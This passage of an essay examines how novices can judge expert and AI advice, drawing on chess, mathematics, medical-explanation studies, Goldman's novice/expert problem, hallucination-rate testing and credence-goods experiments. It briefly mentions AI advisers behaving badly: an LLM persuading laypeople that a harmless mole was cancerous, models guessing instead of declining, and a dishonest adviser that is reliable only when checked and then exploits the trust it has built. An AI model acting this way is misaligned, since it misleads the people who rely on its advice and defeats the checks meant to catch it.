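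Overall, the scores rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, but almost half of the gain came from one player. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so practice or an easier second set could explain some of the gain. With another pattern, a grandmaster found the right move beforehand and then missed one afterwards. Learning to predict AlphaZero's moves is also different from learning to recognise its mistakes, which is what someone judging an adviser needs to do.

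A chess grandmaster who can't find a good move can still learn why it is good from a few lines of analysis, because they already know nearly everything else needed to understand it. A beginner who can't find the move either would learn almost nothing from the same analysis.

### Mathematicians reworking AI proofs

Mathematicians were in a similar position in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points on a plane. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, and believed the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0.

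The model's proof was valid, but *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version that is easier for people to follow. Will Sawin, a coauthor, read the original and saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used several. The shorter version gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the next question was how large ε could be. According to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), someone asked this on the website MathOverflow the day after OpenAI's announcement and had an answer two days later. Sawin also wrote a paper on the question. People simplified the proof and used it to tackle new questions, which is a good result on Armstrong's exam, even if some of them had help from AI.

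W. T. Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert without a hint can still try every possibility, but a hint made up of k yes-or-no choices can replace up to 2^k attempts. If a hint settles ten such choices and each combination takes a week to explore, an expert without it could need 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years. For Erdős's problem, one very useful hint would have been to look for a counterexample. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

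So an extremely short explanation can still help an expert a great deal, which counts against the claim in the dilemma that experts gain nothing. How much explanation people need depends on what they already know. Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, was soon convinced that the model's proof was right, while Gowers, a Fields Medalist, lacked the background to assess it in detail.

Reworking a proof can also let people predict things that checking it would not. The map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture sends two different points to the same place, which anyone can confirm by arithmetic with fractions. In the explanation on Terence Tao's blog, What's new, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and most cubics split into such a pair in three ways. For example, any of the three factors of (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) can be the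 linear polynomial. Someone who understands this will expect a third point to land in the same place, and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) does.

This work takes time. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, mentions a concern that the proofs OpenAI has released don't provide insight. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a mathematicians' social network, calls turning a 100-page AI proof into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort" and thinks OpenAI's employees should do it. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, and points out that the need to understand the results limits how fast anyone can go, however good AI becomes.

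### People who know less

Explanations have been less useful to people with little background. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the crime task. Each participant made 32 predictions and could revise each one after seeing an AI's prediction.

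Some participants also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- which factors mattered most to the AI in general
- how much each factor had counted for or against this prediction
- similar past cases
- what would have had to be different for the AI to predict the opposite

*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether explanations helped people understand the AI, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these. On the crime task, explanations that showed how much each factor had counted worked better than the other kinds. An explanation that gives an area's altitude as a reason for predicting spruce can help only someone who has some idea where spruce grows.

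But the two tasks differ in ways besides how much people know about them, and people rated their own knowledge. The experiment also tested whether people understood the AI, not whether they got better at recognising forests.

Doctors who are not radiologists know a good deal about X-rays but less than specialists do. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 117 such doctors and 106 radiologists a diagnosis for each of eight chest X-rays. On some of the X-rays, arrows marked the area that supported the diagnosis. In the six cases the researchers analysed, arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = .042). The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not statistically significant.

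Every diagnosis in the experiment was correct, and the researchers counted doctors as accurate if they agreed with it. The arrows therefore made doctors more likely to accept correct advice, but the experiment didn't measure how often they would accept wrong advice. So it doesn't show that an explanation helps people who know less to tell the two apart. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice. The experiment is also weak evidence that arrows help non-radiologists more than radiologists, since the two gains differ by only about two points and the radiologists had less room to improve. The researchers would have had to test the doctors on new X-rays without advice to find out whether the arrows taught them anything.

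*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested whether people learned from an AI's help with questions about nutrition. People who saw the AI's recommendation along with an explanation made better choices at the time but learned nothing measurable. People who saw only the explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", had to work out the answer themselves, and they made better choices and learned.

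### When help gets in the way of learning

Getting help and learning show the same difference in school mathematics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, and those who had received hints scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

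GPT-4 is an old model now, and a smaller trial from late 2025 had more encouraging results. Google's LearnLM drafted messages to pupils in five British secondary schools, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. Pupils with this help solved 66% of new problems on later topics, compared with 61% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 pupils, but it suggests that AI can help people learn when a tutor checks its messages first.

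How much guidance helps also depends on what the learner already knows. Guidance that helps beginners can hinder more advanced learners, a pattern educational psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues found it with trainees studying electrical diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagrams included written explanations, but after further training they learned more from the diagrams alone. The usual account is that people who know the material still have to read the text and match it with what they know, which uses up attention.

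The effect supports the dilemma's claim about experts, since explaining something they already know can hinder them. The grandmasters and mathematicians are consistent with this because the ideas were new to them. But the effect is evidence against the claim that explanations can only persuade novices. Beginners given good guidance do better on later problems they solve alone, and persuasion wouldn't give them that ability.

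However, the guidance in these experiments was correct. Beginners would probably learn from incorrect guidance too, and they would be the least able to notice the errors. A novice can therefore learn to judge from a reliable teacher, but learning well doesn't help them find out whether the teacher is reliable.

### Looking for something both sides know

Teaching has to start from something the listener already knows, and finding it can take a long time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) gives the example of an engineer explaining to a doctor a diagnosis from a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The engineer might start with mathematics that the doctor can't follow. Comparing the trees to second opinions would work, but the engineer may not think of it before the consultation ends.

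In their model, the explainer knows N_R concepts, and the listener already knows N_K of them. The explainer tries one concept at a time until one is familiar to the listener, and then builds up from there to the new idea. The average number of attempts is

$$E(T)=\frac{N_R}{N_K+1}$$

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and the listener shares two of them, this takes 100 attempts on average. With nine shared concepts it takes 30, and with 29 it takes ten. A little more shared knowledge therefore saves many attempts when the listener shares very little to begin with.

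Giving up can be rational even when an explanation exists. Suppose the listener has no idea how much knowledge they share with the explainer, and every possible amount seems equally likely. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the two probably share less than the listener thought, so the chance falls to about a third for the second attempt and, if that fails too, to a quarter for the third. If each attempt takes effort equal to 30% of the value of success, the listener should stop after two failures, even though a third attempt might have worked.

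The listener then has to reject the advice or take it on trust. Trust is more practical than explanation when the two sides share little knowledge, when time is short, or when understanding would be worth little. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute, because people who accept something on trust can't adapt it to a new situation or explain it to anyone else.

They also conclude that explaining gets harder as the explainer's knowledge grows, so people may always have to trust advanced AI. This conclusion depends on the explainer having no idea which concepts to try first, but a good teacher finds out by asking. For example, an engineer who begins with "What do you do when you're unsure of a diagnosis?" may learn straight away that the listener knows about second opinions.

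The model also assumes an honest explainer and a listener who accepts any chain of ideas that starts from something familiar, so it leaves out the problem the dilemma raises. In the dermatology study, the LLM started from a concept it shared with the lay participants, that one half of a shape may not match the other, and linked it to melanoma. In the model's terms, the explanation succeeded at the first attempt, although the mole was harmless.

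Learning to judge moles takes much more than a familiar starting point. Suppose it takes 40 hours of practice on photographs with known diagnoses. A family doctor who sees 250 suspicious moles a year would spend less than ten minutes of practice per mole, even counting only the first year's moles. A patient with one mole would spend all 40 hours on a single decision, and would do better to ask another doctor.

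## What can a novice go on when no part of the explanation can be checked?

A patient whose two doctors disagree about a mole may be unable to check anything either of them says, and then has only evidence about the doctors themselves to go on. Goldman examines the hardest form of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts, has no usable opinions about their subject, and can't become an expert before the decision is due.

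He compares the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. The question is whether a novice can find out anything similar about experts.

### Judging the speaker by the argument

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and *exoteric* if a novice can find out. Some esoteric statements contain words the novice doesn't know. Others, such as "harmless moles are rarely this lopsided", are easy to understand.

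Experts' arguments consist largely of statements a novice can't check, so a novice can seldom accept a conclusion on the merits of the argument. But the novice may still be able to use the argument to judge the expert's ability. Suppose one doctor answers every objection, while the other leaves several unanswered. The patient can't tell whether the answers are correct, but may infer that the first doctor knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this *indirect* justification.

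Performance in argument is one of five kinds of evidence he considers:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how people qualified to assess expertise rate them, including through degrees and licences
- whether either has an interest or bias that could distort their advice
- how often each has been right before

The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that people use these signs, but argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that using them well enough to settle a real dispute takes expertise of its own.

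The objection is strongest against using performance in argument as a sign of expertise. Goldman himself warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy adds that a well-prepared debater will outperform a real expert who isn't a skilled debater, and that industries with something to hide can afford good debaters. The beginner in the second chess game, who was sure his honest adviser was lying, had trouble with this sign too. The sign is weaker still with LLMs, because they can reply fluently to almost any objection.

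### How much does agreement add?

A second opinion seems more promising, since the patient only has to count. But Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement can be worthless even if that expert is as reliable as the first. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y mean that the first and second experts believe it. Then

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid\text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

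The last fraction measures what the second expert's agreement adds. It equals 1, meaning the agreement adds nothing, if the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true. A guru's devoted followers are the obvious example, but someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs.

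Similar AI models are a less extreme case. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the listener starts with no idea of the answer. If one model answers "yes", that answer is 80% likely to be right. If the models make mistakes independently, a second "yes" raises this to 94%. But if the second model repeats 90% of the first one's mistakes and 97.5% of its right answers, a second "yes" raises it only to about 81%. Errors can overlap this much in practice. In the experiment with a jury of AI judges, five copies of a small model were barely more accurate than one.

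A second expert's agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their view independently, such as through a different experiment, or if they looked for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and would have disagreed had they found one. Agreement among a few independent experts can therefore be better evidence than agreement among many who rely on the same source.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't always hold. The algebra is correct, so exceptions can arise only where the last fraction isn't 1. One such case is a guru whose followers chose him because he had often been right. The number of followers is then some evidence that he is right now, even if they never question him. Extra copies of an AI model don't provide this kind of evidence, because nobody chose them for agreeing with a model that had proved reliable.

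Levy raises the more practical difficulty that outsiders can't tell how independent experts are of one another. Scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and the right amount of deference differs from one field to the next. A novice who hears climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as "groupthink" would need to know a lot about climate science to see why the deference within the field is healthy.

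This is a good objection to treating a head count as proof, but a novice can sometimes tell that two opinions are not independent. A patient who asks the same chatbot twice, or asks two doctors who have both read the same AI report, knows that the second opinion may only repeat the first. The patient can then look for a doctor who hasn't seen the report.

### Qualifications and conflicts of interest

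A medical degree shows that other doctors once judged its holder competent. This helps a patient rule out an impostor, but not choose between two doctors who both have degrees. Long-running disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Levy points out that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. A novice who asks other experts which side to believe must still choose which experts to ask.

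Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored reports mainly on their better drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole difference. Either way, a reader learns little when a company-funded report isn't unfavourable, because so few are, and would learn much more from an unfavourable one.

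But both sides may have something to gain. Climate sceptics say that scientists depend on grants, which is often true. According to Levy, it takes expertise to see why this distorts research less than industry money does. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer, and this choice of topics misled the public even though each study could be sound.

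### Predictions that come due

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answers would seem unable to judge the expert's past answers either. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one.

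Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can see that it works again after the engineer's visit. A question like how to fix it has many possible answers, so a right one is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Yes-or-no predictions take longer to provide good evidence. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be an expert who gets 90% of such predictions right or a pretender who gets half of them right by guessing. If nine out of ten predictions come true, the odds that the adviser is an expert rise to about 40 to 1. The novice doesn't need to understand the reasons for any of the predictions.

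This calculation assumes that the novice picked the adviser before seeing the results. If luck alone decided which half of all investment funds beat the average each year, about two funds in 2,000 would do so ten years running. A salesman can show the tennis club's treasurer one of those two. The treasurer also needs to know how many funds the salesman could have picked from to learn anything from a fund's ten good years.

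Levy accepts that track records help in simple cases but thinks they fail when people most need them. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also disagree about what happened. Studies have linked the recession that began in 2008 to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, while other evidence suggests that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on the effects of a past recession, a novice can't use those effects to judge economists' predictions. Levy also argues that if records that anyone can read were a useful criterion, people would already have used them.

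That last argument works for famous public disputes but not for most of the choices people face. If a simple record could have settled the dispute over climate change, it probably would have done so long ago, so the disputes that survive are the ones that records don't settle. But a patient choosing a surgeon this week has a new question, and nobody has yet looked up the surgeons' results for them. A novice can therefore still use a track record when the adviser committed to an answer in advance, anyone can see how it turned out, and the record includes the failures. The objection does rule out track records for advice like the mechanic's, where nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

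### Extending trust

If Levy is right about the other signs, people mostly use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts their staff, and someone who trusts a fringe institute trusts its staff. Both may check qualifications and funding equally carefully, but the first person does better because they started with better sources.

Levy compares a novice who judges between experts to a physicist who pronounces on epidemiology. Other philosophers call what the physicist does "epistemic trespassing" and consider the physicist's verdict unreliable. Levy sees no reason why a novice's verdict should be any better. His earlier paper *Do your own research!* (2022) recommends that laypeople research expert topics to understand them better rather than to decide who is right.

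Levy's main proposal is to change the novice's environment so that the sources people find easiest to trust are also the reliable ones. When people began to trade with strangers, they could no longer rely on knowing a seller's reputation, and trade associations and regulation partly took its place. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, but admits that it will be hard to create them without giving too much power to governments or companies.

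### The record of an AI adviser

Independent testing of AI models is one such arrangement. The firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions and records how often they answer correctly. It also measures how often they guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

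These rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time. In late October the firm had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The difference determines how much a novice can infer from the fact that a model answered at all. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 72% of its answers are right. If the other guesses on 4% of the rest, it gives one or two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers are right. The novice can't check any of these answers but has much better reason to accept the second model's.

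A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest rate, 1%. A model could achieve this by declining almost every question it couldn't answer, even if it could answer very few.

A chatbot's record also goes out of date faster than a surgeon's, because last year's results may be for a different model with a similar name. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between two successive OpenAI models.

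Who keeps the record also matters. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its own published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model. A user has no way to tell whether the change was an honest correction.

Even an accurate and independent record covers only questions with known answers, and the novice's question may be of another kind. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* describes a similar difficulty with human experts, whose authority can have limits too fine for laypeople to see. A novice knows that someone is a skin specialist, but not which questions about skin the specialist can answer reliably.

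Jason Wei's "verifier's law" gives another reason to expect AI models to do worse on questions nobody can check. If it is right, a model's record on checkable questions comes from the tasks on which training works best. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This fits the expectation, but it is one commentator's opinion and not a measurement.

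A dishonest adviser could also give reliable advice only when someone is likely to check it, then exploit the resulting trust, as one of the liars in the first chess game planned to do.

The best record for a novice to go on is an adviser's accuracy on similar questions whose answers later became known. For a patient with a mole, this would be how often the adviser was right about moles that a laboratory later examined. But doctors mostly send suspicious-looking moles to the laboratory, so the record would be a weaker guide to the adviser's accuracy on ordinary ones.

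### Markets where buyers can't judge quality

Economists call repairs and medical treatment *credence goods* when the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss finding that an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in ways besides knowledge, but the gap is what one would expect if some patients have operations they don't need.

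Dulleck and colleagues set up an artificial market with 936 students to find out which rules protect buyers. Each buyer needed either a cheap service or an expensive one, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. A service was worth 10 points to the buyer if it met the need and nothing if it fell short. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. In each of 16 rounds, buyers saw the prices and decided whether to trade.

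The researchers compared two rules. Under *liability*, sellers had to provide a service that met the buyer's need. Under *verifiability*, sellers had to charge for the service they actually provided, so buyers knew which service they received but not whether it was the one they needed.

In theory, either rule should have been enough. Under verifiability, a seller could charge 6 points for the cheap service and 10 for the expensive one and earn 4 either way, so buyers would see that the seller had nothing to gain by cheating them. But sellers rarely did this. Most set prices that made the cheap service more profitable, as 6 and 8 would, and then often provided it to buyers who needed the expensive one.

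| | No liability | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | About 50% | Over 80% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | Under 20% | Over 80% |

Adding verifiability did not significantly change these figures. The rate at which sellers provided too little was 53% with neither rule and 60% with verifiability alone.

Like the fund's low fees, verifiability gave buyers a fact that didn't answer their question. Liability worked even though buyers learned nothing from it about what they needed, because it stopped sellers from providing too little.

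Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but buyers still often got too little when sellers had no liability. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. This is weak evidence against track records, because buyers knew only about their own few dealings with each seller, not how the seller had treated others.

Liability is less reliable in practice than it was in the experiment. The experiment's rules made it impossible for a liable seller to provide too little, but a patient has to notice the harm, prove it and win compensation. The sellers also always knew what the buyer needed, whereas an adviser who doesn't know the answer can't give it under any rule.

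Liability can give an adviser a reason to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. Suppose an adviser earns £10 for each answer and pays £100 for each wrong one. Answering is profitable only if the chance of being wrong is below 10%, so an adviser who can judge that chance will decline the other questions. Getting an answer is then evidence that it is right, even if the novice doesn't understand the explanation. If only half of all mistakes come to light, the adviser will answer whenever the chance of being wrong is below 20%. If no mistakes come to light, as when a mechanic replaces brake pads that had years left in them, the penalty doesn't protect the novice.
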